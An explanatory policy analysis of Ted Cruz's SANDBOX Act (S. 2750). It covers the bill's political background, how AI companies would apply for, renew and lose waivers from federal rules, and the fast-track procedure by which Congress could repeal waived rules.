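# Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act: federal waivers for AI companies and the case for deregulation

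## Where the bill came from: the AI Action Plan, the state-law moratorium and Cruz's framework

The SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) is a US Senate bill that would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that affect their artificial intelligence (AI) products. A waiver could suspend a rule or modify it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, would run the programme, and Congress would get a fast procedure for repealing rules permanently. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, introduced the bill on 10 September 2025, and it has not become law.

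Cruz chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. According to Jakub Kraus's Lawfare analysis, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026), the committee has handled about 37 percent of all AI bills in the Senate since January 2025, compared with 16 percent for the next-highest committee. Cruz had also led the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexually explicit deepfakes, into law.

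Cruz's position has not helped the SANDBOX Act much. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its referral to his own committee on the day he introduced it. The American Institute of Physics tracks the bill under its full name, the *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, and as of June 2026 listed no cosponsors and no action after introduction. Opponents still took the bill seriously. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress attacked it in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* as a mechanism for broad federal deregulation. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

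### Sandboxes, statutes and rules

A regulatory sandbox lets firms try a product for a limited time under relaxed rules or close supervision. The firm can test the product on real customers, and the regulator can see what goes wrong before deciding how to treat such products in general. Britain started a sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and the first American ones followed its model, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release accompanying the bill, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Some sandboxes keep every rule in force and offer little more than advice from the regulator, but Cruz's bill would relax the rules.

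Which rules it could relax depends on the difference between a statute and an agency rule. A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the president's signature. Statutes tend to be general, and many authorise or order a federal agency to set the details in rules, or regulations. The agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version, which binds companies as long as it stays within the powers the statute gave the agency. Agencies also publish guidance, which explains how they read the law but does not bind anyone by itself. An agency can change its own rules, generally by repeating this procedure, but only Congress can change a statute.

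Under the bill, a company could ask for a waiver from a "covered provision." The term covers nearly any federal agency rule, along with its guidance, but not statutes. Kraus points out that this includes rules Congress expressly ordered agencies to write.

The distinction matters in lending, for example. When OSTP asked the public which federal rules were holding back AI, the US Chamber of Commerce recommended relaxing the requirement that lenders explain why they turned an applicant down, since some AI models are hard to explain. That requirement is in both a statute and a regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the act, adds that citing internal standards or a failing score is not enough. A waiver could lift Regulation B's ban on such answers, but the statute would still require the lender to give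 specific reasons. How much the waiver helped would depend on how a court read that duty.

Other requests to OSTP concerned provisions with less basis in statute. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted the Federal Reserve to exempt generative AI from 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of quantitative models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that transport regulations written for vehicles with a human at the controls could slow the introduction of autonomous cars, drones and ships.

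### What the AI Action Plan recommended

Cruz presented the bill as a way to carry out White House policy. On 23 July 2025 the administration had published America's AI Action Plan, a list of measures to speed up AI development. Among other things, it recommended setting up regulatory sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence" around the country, where researchers, start-ups and established companies could "rapidly deploy and test AI tools" and would commit in return to sharing data and results openly. The recommendation does not mention waivers, and it leaves the work to regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission, with support from the Commerce Department's programme for evaluating AI.

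The bill goes much further. It would let OSTP grant waivers that the responsible agency had refused, and it would cover rules across the whole federal government. Waivers would last up to two years, and renewals could extend them to ten. OSTP would also send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend. The Senate Commerce Committee is right that the Action Plan urged a sandbox, and adds that Cruz had called for one earlier. But the White House had not endorsed letting OSTP overrule the agencies.

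Cruz introduced the bill on the morning of a hearing about the Action Plan. The witness was Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, who would run the programme under the bill. In his opening statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, Cruz cited Kratsios's testimony that the executive branch can only go so far on its own. President Trump had already revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office, and within a month the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had taken AI guidance off their websites. Trump also told agencies to plan to revoke ten existing rules for every new one.

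Kraus therefore suggests that the bill may change less than it seems, because some of its likely targets are already gone. This argument is strongest for executive orders and guidance, which an administration can withdraw quickly. Binding rules take much longer to undo, so a waiver would matter most for them.

### The fight over state laws

Cruz wanted to remove state rules as well as federal ones. States had begun to pass their own AI laws, and many Republicans and technology companies wanted Congress to preempt them, meaning that federal law would override state law.

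The first attempt came in the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. In May the House passed a version with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules exclude provisions that have no real bearing on federal money. To meet that requirement, Cruz made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funds. He maintained that the condition applied only to $500 million in new money. Opponents read his text as covering the entire $42 billion broadband programme, so that a state might have to choose between enforcing its AI laws and receiving money for rural internet connections.

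Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the moratorium from the bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin somewhat exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike once it was clear that he had lost.

Republicans revived preemption within months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language, this time for the annual defence bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, it attracts proposals that could not pass alone. This attempt also failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that, in its words, "threaten to stymie innovation". The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such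 laws in court and again used broadband money to put pressure on states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so lasting preemption still required Congress.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that requested both regulatory sandboxes and the preemption of state laws. Cruz had kept the two apart, with a bill for the first and only a statement of principle for the second. (Some opponents think the separation illusory: the AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* treats the SANDBOX Act as itself a kind of moratorium on state laws, whereas Kraus reads the bill as leaving them in place.)

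By the summer, supporters of preemption were pairing it with new requirements for AI companies. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft with a three-year preemption, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) identifies it as the 269-page Great American AI Act. The draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Its preemption was shorter and narrower than the 2025 moratorium. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as covering state laws on AI development. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little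 about the dangers of advanced AI.

A Senate draft that Reuters reported in September 2026 offered states' defenders still more. It would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to guard against harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft appears to have come out of talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat. If so, Cruz spent the SANDBOX Act's second year negotiating new federal controls on AI. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill under discussion the most likely vehicle for action that year, although the senators disagreed about how far it should go.

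The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the Commerce Committee would not act before the November election. Cruz told them that any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. As of early December, it is unclear whether a markup will take place or whether the bill includes any of the sandbox.

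The election has since weakened Cruz's position. Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*), so he will probably lose the committee chair in January. Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is running for Senate majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Trump can still veto such laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to push Congress towards lighter regulation. That might leave room for a sandbox. Senators have already put a narrower one for finance into the CLARITY Act, though a coalition objected in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI*. Cruz's own bill, which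 has no Democratic cosponsor, will be harder to pass.

### The five pillars of Cruz's framework

Cruz released the SANDBOX Act together with a broader framework for AI legislation, which he called a starting point for discussion. In his Senate Commerce Committee statement he described five pillars:

1. Unleash American innovation and long-term growth, by speeding up permits for AI infrastructure and giving entrepreneurs more freedom. The sandbox belongs here.
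2. Protect free speech in the age of AI, particularly against foreign governments that try to censor Americans.
3. Prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation, including conflicting state laws.
4. Stop harmful uses of AI against Americans, such as fraud and scams aimed at the elderly.
5. Defend human value and dignity, with more attention to bioethics in federal policy.

Cruz introduced only the sandbox part of his framework as a bill. Preemption of state laws, which the Senate had just rejected 99 to 1, appeared under the third pillar as a call to clarify federal standards, with no bill text. The last two pillars deal with risks from AI, but Kraus finds little substance in them. One item would extend the Take It Down Act's principles to protect schoolchildren, though the act already protects them against sexually explicit deepfakes. He also calls the recommendations on bioethics and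 "AI-Driven Eugenics" somewhat ambiguous.

Cruz's framework also called for action against jawboning, in which officials pressure companies to suppress speech. That proposal has since advanced further than the sandbox. On 16 September 2026 his committee approved a bill on the subject by 18 votes to 10, as Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reported. Cruz sponsored it with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and three Democrats on the committee voted for it. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the bill could apply to officials who ask an AI company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, because no federal standard for AI would authorise the request. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI.

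### Cruz's reasons and Kraus's replies

Cruz rests the case for the SANDBOX Act mainly on competition with China. He argues in the Senate Commerce Committee release that if China wins the race to develop AI, "the world risks an order built on surveillance and coercion," so American companies need room to build without outdated rules in their way. Kraus accepts that leadership in AI could help American security and growth, and that deregulation can sometimes help AI development significantly. But he objects that some of the best tools for competing with China add rules. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, is complex legislation that few people would call deregulation. The proposed Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to carry location tracking to help the government enforce export controls. Kraus also thinks that constraints on AI companies might increase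 public trust, and with it the use of AI.

Cruz's other main argument is historical. In a 2024 op-ed, he and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, credited the growth of the internet economy to President Clinton's "hands-off approach". A fair amount of evidence supports this. Clinton's government published a policy framework that called for the private sector to lead, and he signed both the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which shields online platforms from much liability for what users post, and a temporary ban on new state taxes on internet access. But his government also sued Microsoft under antitrust law, and Congress passed privacy rules for children's data and a copyright law that regulated in some respects and deregulated in others. Kraus also doubts that the early approach continued to work well once social media arrived. In a 2024 survey, 56 percent of teenage users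 said social media hurt their sleep, and 5 percent said it helped.

Cruz uses Europe as the counterexample because it regulated heavily and produced far fewer global technology companies. Kraus replies that most of the major European technology laws came long after the American giants had become dominant. He does cite a survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59 percent of small European technology firms developing AI said that regulation had delayed their products, against 44 percent of American developers. But these recent delays cannot explain a gap that opened decades ago. He thinks Cruz has a stronger point about the burden of dealing with 27 different national regimes when Europe has no common policy. This is a better argument for preempting state laws than for the SANDBOX Act, which is about federal rules.

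The argument from China has a similar weakness. As Kraus observes, many of Cruz's reasons would support deregulating AI by any method and do not explain why a sandbox is the right one. A more specific argument is that old rules, such as transport regulations written for human drivers, can fit new technology badly. Kraus says Cruz does not emphasise this, which is a little unfair, since the press release complains of "outdated or inflexible federal rules". But that complaint supports rewriting a rule at least as well as removing it. Kraus thinks that self-driving cars arguably need new standards, and that it may be a mistake that the bill allows rules to be modified without favouring that over revoking them.

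## How a company would get, keep and lose a waiver

Section 702 of the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) covers waivers from the application form to the end of the programme. OSTP would have a year after enactment to set the programme up. An online lender, for example, might have an AI model that predicts defaults well but whose rejections of particular applicants are hard to explain. The lender might want a waiver from the rule that it give reasons for turning people down, which the Chamber of Commerce asked OSTP to relax.

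### What the lender could ask for

The Chamber was answering a notice that OSTP published about two weeks after Cruz introduced the bill. In its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), OSTP listed outdated assumptions behind existing rules, including that a decision and the reasons for it can be traced to a human. It also said that complete deregulation would not deliver the benefits of AI. OSTP thought waivers could help where companies can still meet a rule's goals more flexibly, but that some obstacles might need legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) rejected the premise that existing laws hinder AI.

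Richards (2025), replying for the Chamber, said the Equal Credit Opportunity Act limits the use of complex models. He asked for an "explainability safe harbor" that would let lenders use them under internal controls while still meeting the act's transparency requirements. But a waiver cannot override the act. Our lender would still have to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal and, under the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020), generally notify them of its decision within 30 days.

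The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which requires the lender to give specific principal reasons for its decision (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*). The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender could ask for a waiver of both the regulation and the commentary.

A waiver would probably not let the lender cite only a low score, because the act would still apply. It might be more useful for letting the lender give approximate explanations. Some lenders could use a second, simpler model to estimate which factors mattered most, but the commentary's accuracy requirement makes such estimates risky. A waiver would remove that risk under the regulation, though a court could still decide that the act requires the real reasons.

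The existing rule is also less demanding than the Chamber's complaint suggests. A lender can simply list "length of residence" as a factor, without explaining how or why it counted against someone. The lender also has some choice of method for picking which factors to report.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on the notices that lenders send after a refusal, one of them specifically about complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault says the circulars took the position that a lender cannot excuse itself by claiming that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The act and the regulation still require lenders to give reasons for a refusal. The CFPB changed Regulation B in July 2026, but the three changes in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not include the rule on reasons. The bureau has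 also scrapped its policies on sandbox approvals and no-action letters, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). A lender that wanted formal relief might therefore find the bill useful, even if the relief were partial.

### From application to agreement

The lender would have to name each provision it wanted waived, explain why, and describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. It would also have to describe a benefit, which could be greater efficiency in its own business. It would need a US business, or a plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. The OSTP Director could help it complete the form.

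The Director would then have 14 days to send the application to each applicable agency. For our lender that means the CFPB, and perhaps another regulator that enforces Regulation B against lenders of its type. Each agency would have 90 days to decide and could request one 30-day extension. It would have to consult the private sector and technical experts. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, objects that agencies would have no duty to consult people at risk of harm. The bill does lack such a duty. The public could comment on OSTP's general criteria for assessing risk, but the bill does not require a comment period on each application.

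The agency would weigh the benefits against risks to health and safety and risks of economic damage and unfair or deceptive trade practices. These categories fit the credit example badly. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. Someone who misses out on a loan, or never learns which error in their credit file to correct, suffers no physical harm. The CFPB would probably have to argue that withholding reasons is unfair or deceptive. The agency could mention other risks in its written decision, but the balancing test does not list them.

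If the CFPB were willing to approve a safer version, it would recommend changes. The lender would have 60 days to make them, and the CFPB would have up to 60 more to review the result. After a refusal, the lender could appeal to the Director, who would have 60 days to decide. After an approval, the Director would have 45 days to provide a written agreement. The waiver would take effect only when the parties had entered into that agreement.

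| Step | Agency approves at first review | Agency refuses twice, Director approves on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Director forwards the application | 14 days | 14 days |
| Agency's first review | 90 days | 120 days, with extension |
| Lender amends the application | – | 60 days |
| Agency's second review | – | 60 days |
| Director decides the appeal | – | 60 days |
| Director provides the agreement | 45 days | 45 days |
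| **Total** | **149 days** | **359 days** |

These are maximums, and an enthusiastic agency could approve an application in a week, so the fastest route might take far less than five months. The slowest could take more than a year, because the bill sets no deadline for filing an appeal or signing the agreement.

If an application involved several agencies and only some agreed, the Director would approve only the parts that had the responsible agency's consent. This works when each agency has its own rule, but the bill does not explain what happens when two agencies enforce the same rule and disagree about waiving it.

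### When an agency does not answer

If the CFPB missed its deadline, the Director would have to presume that it did not object. The Director "may proceed with the application" at that point but does not have to, and the lender would still need a signed agreement. Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* overstates this by describing it as granting waivers automatically.

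The presumption puts the burden on anyone who wants to keep a rule in force, as Anna Aurilio of the Economic Security Project argues in The American Prospect. She also warns that companies could submit more applications than short-staffed agencies could read. This seems a serious problem, because the bill does not limit how many applications a company can file or how many rules each one can include. Refusing an application would also take more work than ignoring it, since the agency would have to explain the risks, estimate how likely they are and show why partial approval would not work.

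An agency's failure to answer could also weaken the safeguards. Under the bill, the agreement contains terms to reduce the risks described in the agency's written decision, and the lender's public warning draws on that decision too. If the CFPB never answered, there would be no written decision, and the bill, read literally, would let the lender sign an agreement with no terms for reducing risk. The Director could presumably insist on some, but nothing requires the Director to do so.

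The presumption applies to the agency's first deadline. For the 60-day second review, the bill does not specify what silence means.

### Overruling the agency

On appeal, the Director would decide whether the lender had "sufficiently" addressed the concerns in the CFPB's decision. If so, the Director would have to approve the application and explain in writing how the lender had dealt with those concerns. Otherwise the Director would have to deny it. Public Citizen calls this power to override agencies unprecedented.

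The bill puts some limits on the Director's power to approve the waiver. The Director would have to answer the agency's objections, and could not approve it simply because AI is important or because a faster lending market would be worth the risk. It is unclear how much this would constrain the Director, who would also judge whether the answer was good enough, possibly on an application that OSTP had helped to write.

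On a plain reading of the bill, the CFPB's head might also be able to resist by refusing to sign the waiver agreement. A waiver takes effect only after the applicant enters into an agreement with both the Director and "the head of the agency", and the bill makes no exception for an agency head whom the Director has overruled. The law firm Steptoe describes the agreement as one with the Director alone, which may be what the drafters intended. In practice, a president who wanted the waiver could pressure the agency head to sign.

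It is also unclear how someone would challenge the Director's decision in court. The bill lists decisions that count as final agency action, which normally makes them open to judicial review. The list includes the agency's original decision, the grant of a renewal, the Director's failure to provide an agreement, and revocation, but not the Director's decision on appeal. A court might still review that decision under ordinary administrative law, because the bill does not describe the list as complete. But someone who objected to an override would first have to argue that they could sue, while a company challenging the agency's original refusal would not.

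### Director-submitted applications

The Director could also apply for a waiver without waiting for a company to ask. The only stated condition is that the Director believes the waiver would advance the development, deployment or use of AI in the United States. A company's application has to describe risks and ways to reduce them, but the bill does not expressly require this of the Director. The Director would find many candidates for waivers in the responses to OSTP's request for information.

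These applications would go to the agencies with the same deadlines and the same presumption if an agency did not respond. If the CFPB refused one, the Director would have to prepare a statement responding to its objections and then decide whether that response was adequate. As Kraus puts it, OSTP could decide whether to approve its own appeal. The argument that the override is a neutral check on cautious agencies is weakest here, because the person deciding the appeal would already support the waiver. Michael Kratsios, the current Director, told Cruz at the September 2025 hearing that he would support the bill's approach (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*).

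If the Director applied for a waiver and won it, the Director would publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone could then apply to use it. Each applicant would need its own written agreement but would not have to persuade the agency again that the rule should be waived. The American Prospect describes this as happening after every grant, but the bill's text limits it to applications from the Director. So if our lender won a waiver through its own application, a rival would have to start from the beginning.

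### Renewal, revocation and the end of the programme

The lender would need four renewals to keep its two-year waiver for the full ten years. The Director would decide on each renewal without a CFPB vote, and would have to grant it unless circumstances had materially changed or the lender had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach. An agency's approval of a two-year trial could therefore lead to a ten-year exemption. New evidence of harm might count as a material change, but the Director would decide whether it did.

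Ending a waiver early would be harder. If the lender broke its agreement, the Director would give it 30 days to correct the problem and could allow further 30-day periods. If the problem remained, the Director could revoke the waiver but would not have to. The bill does not expressly make harm caused by a product a ground for revocation. If the model rejected thousands of creditworthy people but this broke no term of the agreement, the waiver would apparently continue until the next renewal. A careful agency would therefore try to put measurable limits into the agreement, such as a maximum error rate.

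The lender could also give up the waiver early, after reporting how it had made sure that doing so would not harm customers. It would then have to comply with the rule again.

Steptoe points out that the bill stops agencies from punishing a company "during the period for which the waiver or modification is in effect", but does not state whether they could punish it later for what it did during that time. Steptoe thinks the drafters probably meant the protection to last. If a court disagreed, our lender could be at risk of a lawsuit for years, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally allows lawsuits for five years after a violation. It is also unclear whether the waiver would protect the lender's employees, or an outside firm that supplied the model.

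The programme would end 12 years after the Director established it. A company that joined in the fifth year could not expect a full ten-year waiver, although the bill does not specify what would happen to waivers still running then.

### How much a waiver could cover

Critics are right that the bill is very broad. Its definition of a rule comes from *5 U.S.C. § 804*, which leaves out rules aimed at particular parties, rules on agency management or personnel, and internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. The bill adds guidance, bulletins and lists of frequently asked questions. Its definition of an agency, from *5 U.S.C. § 551*, covers nearly every federal authority apart from Congress, the courts and some military bodies. Steptoe suggests that companies could seek waivers from health privacy rules, export controls on AI hardware and guidance on sharing prices with competitors.

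The bill defines an "artificial intelligence product or service" as any product or service that uses or contains AI "in whole or in part". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told The American Prospect that this could include almost anything with a computer component, and the wording supports him. A company would have to explain why it needed the waiver, but the bill does not expressly require the waived rule to concern the AI in the product. It also does not cap the number of customers, though it describes the programme as operating "on a limited basis".

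The bill would allow waivers of agency rules but not of statutes, however, so some critics overstate its reach. The American Prospect wrongly claims that xAI could get a waiver from the Clean Air Act for its data centres, and that an employer could escape Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards makes a similar mistake when it says the bill could arguably apply to "any law or regulation". A company could seek relief from an emissions rule that the Environmental Protection Agency wrote under the Clean Air Act, and that might matter a great deal, but it would still have to obey the act itself.

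Cruz defended the bill at the hearing by saying that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. Companies with waivers would still have to follow statutes, but they would be exempt from the rules OSTP had waived for them, which their competitors would still have to follow.

### What consumers and states could still do

A waiver could not remove a consumer's existing right to sue for actual damages or an equitable remedy, such as an order to stop a practice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, which the bill does not mention. A lender could argue that a waiver of Regulation B protected it from claims for punitive damages based only on that regulation.

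The protection also refers only to consumers, so environmental groups and people living near a data centre may not qualify. Steptoe says it is unclear whether they could bring the "citizen suits" that some statutes allow on the public's behalf. The American Prospect was therefore wrong about waiving the Clean Air Act, but had some reason to worry that lawsuits to enforce it could be blocked.

Companies would have 72 hours to report any incident involving harm to a consumer's health and safety, economic damage, or an unfair or deceptive practice. Steptoe points out that the 72 hours start when the incident occurs, not when the company discovers it. If an audit showed that our lender had been sending misleading explanations for months, the lender would already have missed the deadline. It would also have to keep records and file reports near the start, after the midpoint and before the end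 of its waiver.

A company with a waiver would have to disclose on a website, or by similar public means, that it was taking part in the programme, that it was still liable for damage and, where relevant, that its product might not work as intended. The bill would also require the agreement and the incident reports, which the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards overlooks when it says this notice is all that the bill would require for consumers. But the coalition is right that the notice is weak, because a person refused a loan might never see it.

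State laws would probably remain in force as well. Branch told The American Prospect that a company with a waiver from federal law would claim that state law no longer applied to it either. Some companies may well try this. Courts sometimes set aside a state law that obstructs a federal purpose, even when Congress has not explicitly told them to.

The U.S. Senate bill's text does little to support them, because it has no preemption clause and says the programme does not affect any law outside a waiver. It also tells the Director to coordinate with similar state programmes and to accept joint applications for projects that need both federal and state relief. Companies would have little reason to seek state relief if a federal waiver already displaced state law. Steptoe also concludes that states could probably still enforce their laws. The argument Branch predicts would be even weaker for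 our lender, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act preserves state laws on credit discrimination unless they are inconsistent with it, and bars the CFPB from finding a state law inconsistent if it gives applicants greater protection.

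## How Congress could make a waiver permanent

Section 703 of the bill gives Congress a fast procedure for repealing or amending the waived rules themselves, for every company. Congress could not use that procedure to check OSTP by canceling a waiver or overruling the Director. If members of Congress thought OSTP had been wrong to let an online lender give vaguer reasons for refusing applicants, they would have to pass an ordinary law to end the waiver. The president could veto that law, and probably would, since the waiver would have come from the president's own office.

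Congress could refuse to repeal the rule, but this would not affect the waiver either, and the lender could go on renewing it.

### The special message

The procedure starts with a "special message" from the Director to Congress, due each year by the first day after 1 May on which both chambers are in session. A letter posted by the Writers Guild of America West points out that presidents usually send such messages, and about major initiatives. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Director's message would list:

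- every rule that the programme had waived or modified, and how many times;
- every rule for which an application had failed, how many times, and a summary of the reasons;
- every rule that the Director thought Congress should repeal, "for any reason", with a brief rationale;
- every rule that the Director thought Congress should amend, with new wording and a brief rationale.

The bill describes these recommendations as the result of companies "being able to operate safely without" the rules, which would tie them to evidence from the sandbox. But the words "for any reason" weaken that tie considerably, and the Director could apparently recommend repealing a rule that no company had ever asked to waive. An opponent might object that the fast procedure covers only rules identified under the introductory passage, so such a rule does not qualify. This objection would fail in the House, where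 the bill waives all points of order (procedural objections). In the Senate, the presiding officer would have to rule on it.

The Director would also have to explain why each waived rule, and each rule for which a waiver application had failed, "should be amended or repealed". Read literally, this would not let the Director report that a trial went badly and the rule should stay. Even a company whose application failed could get OSTP to argue against the rule. The drafters may have meant to require an explanation only for rules the Director wanted to change.

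The section also describes the programme as established under "section 5107(b)". The bill has no such section, and the reference is presumably left over from an earlier draft.

The Director could have to send the first special message before the programme had produced any evidence. OSTP would have a year to set up the programme, but the bill makes no exception to the May deadline for the first year. If the president signed the bill in March, the Director would have to send Congress a message about two months later, possibly before any company had applied. The programme would close after 12 years, but the bill sets no end date for the special messages, so the Director could apparently keep recommending repeals after that.

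### From the message to a vote

Once the message arrived, any member of either chamber could introduce a joint resolution of approval. Like a bill, it would have to pass both chambers and then go to the president. The resolution could contain only a list of one or more rules from the message and a provision that immediately repealed or amended them. The bill does not expressly require members to use the Director's wording, so a member might be able to propose a different amendment, perhaps even one that made a rule stricter.

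Most bills fail because a committee never acts on them. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* counts this "power to do nothing" among a committee's most important powers. Cruz's bill would remove that power for this resolution, which would automatically leave the committee in each chamber after 10 legislative days. A legislative day lasts until the chamber adjourns. The Senate sometimes recesses overnight instead, so one legislative day there can last several calendar days, and Senate leaders could use this to delay the deadline.

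In the House, a member could move to take up the resolution starting on the third legislative day after the committee stage. Members would vote on that motion without debate. If it passed, they would debate the resolution for two hours, divided equally between the sides, and then vote on it without amendments.

The House majority can already impose limits like these on itself, so the larger change would be to who could force a vote. House leaders normally keep measures they dislike off the floor. Under the bill, any member could apparently force a vote on whether to consider repealing a rule. The majority could still vote no or set the whole procedure aside. The Congressional Research Service explains that fast-track procedures bind a chamber no more than its other rules do, even when they are written into law.

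In the Senate, a member could move to take up the resolution at any time after the committee stage, again without debate. If the Senate passed a resolution first, the House committee would get only two legislative days to consider it. The bill sets this shorter limit only for the House, although The American Prospect describes it as applying to whichever chamber acts second.

Both chambers would have to finish within 60 legislative days of receiving the message, a period that usually spans several months. The bill makes this deadline part of the definition of a joint resolution of approval, so a resolution that missed it would lose its special status. Opponents could therefore win just by delaying, if the Senate's rules let them.

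### Could a senator filibuster?

The Senate has no general limit on debate, and a simple majority normally cannot end one. Senators who lack the votes to defeat a measure can therefore filibuster it, which means trying to keep it from reaching a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes how the Senate can end a filibuster through "cloture". Sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and 60 senators normally have to support it. If the motion succeeds, opponents can still delay the measure by up to 30 more hours.

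Senators can filibuster most bills twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. The SANDBOX Act clearly prevents the first filibuster. Kraus writes that the procedure allows no filibusters and needs only majority votes. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch, is more cautious. He writes in The American Prospect that a senator "likely could not filibuster" because the bill provides no debate time in the Senate.

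Section 703 probably lets senators filibuster the resolution itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, senators can filibuster any question open to debate unless the Senate's rules, a law or a unanimous agreement limits the time. Section 703 limits debate on the resolution in the House but not in the Senate. It sets aside Rule XXII, which contains the cloture procedure, but only for the motion to take up the resolution. It overrides other Senate rules only where they conflict with it, and nothing in the text conflicts with unlimited debate on the resolution.

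The Senate already treats conference reports this way. House and Senate negotiators write these reports as compromise versions of bills. Senators cannot debate the motion to take up a report, but they can filibuster the report itself.

Repealing a rule would therefore probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and in practice some support from both parties. The omission may be an accident, since Cruz had little obvious reason to protect the first step from a filibuster but not the second. However, the Congressional Research Service describes a case from the 1990s in which committees very likely left a fast-track procedure incomplete on purpose, to keep the power to block certain trade resolutions.

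The bill also does not bar senators from amending the resolution, so a filibustering senator can offer amendments to create new questions for debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited or “Fast-Track” Legislative Procedures* (2015) points out that without such a bar, nothing guarantees that the two chambers will agree on the same text.

A determined majority could get around this. If the presiding officer ruled that senators could debate without limit, supporters could appeal, and under the bill the Senate would decide the appeal without debate. A simple majority could then declare that the procedure does limit debate. Senate majorities did something similar in 2013 and 2017, when they set precedents that let a majority end debate on nominations. But this would take a political fight, which Cruz could avoid by adding a time limit on debate to the bill.

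### How it differs from the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel rules that agencies have recently issued, limits Senate debate on a resolution to 10 hours. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) describes this limit and most of the other differences.

| | Congressional Review Act | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
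| Rules it reaches | Recent rules | Rules of any age in the special message |
| What Congress can do | Cancel a whole rule | Repeal or amend a rule |
| Rules per resolution | One | Any number from the message |
| House procedure | No fast track | Automatic release from committee, two hours of debate |
| Release from Senate committee | Petition by 30 senators, after 20 calendar days | Automatic, after 10 legislative days |
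| Senate debate on the resolution | Up to 10 hours | No limit |
| Senate amendments | Barred | Not barred |
| Replacement rule | Agency needs a new law to issue substantially the same rule | No restriction |

The SANDBOX Act's procedure would thus be faster in the House but, as Cruz has written it, weaker in the Senate.

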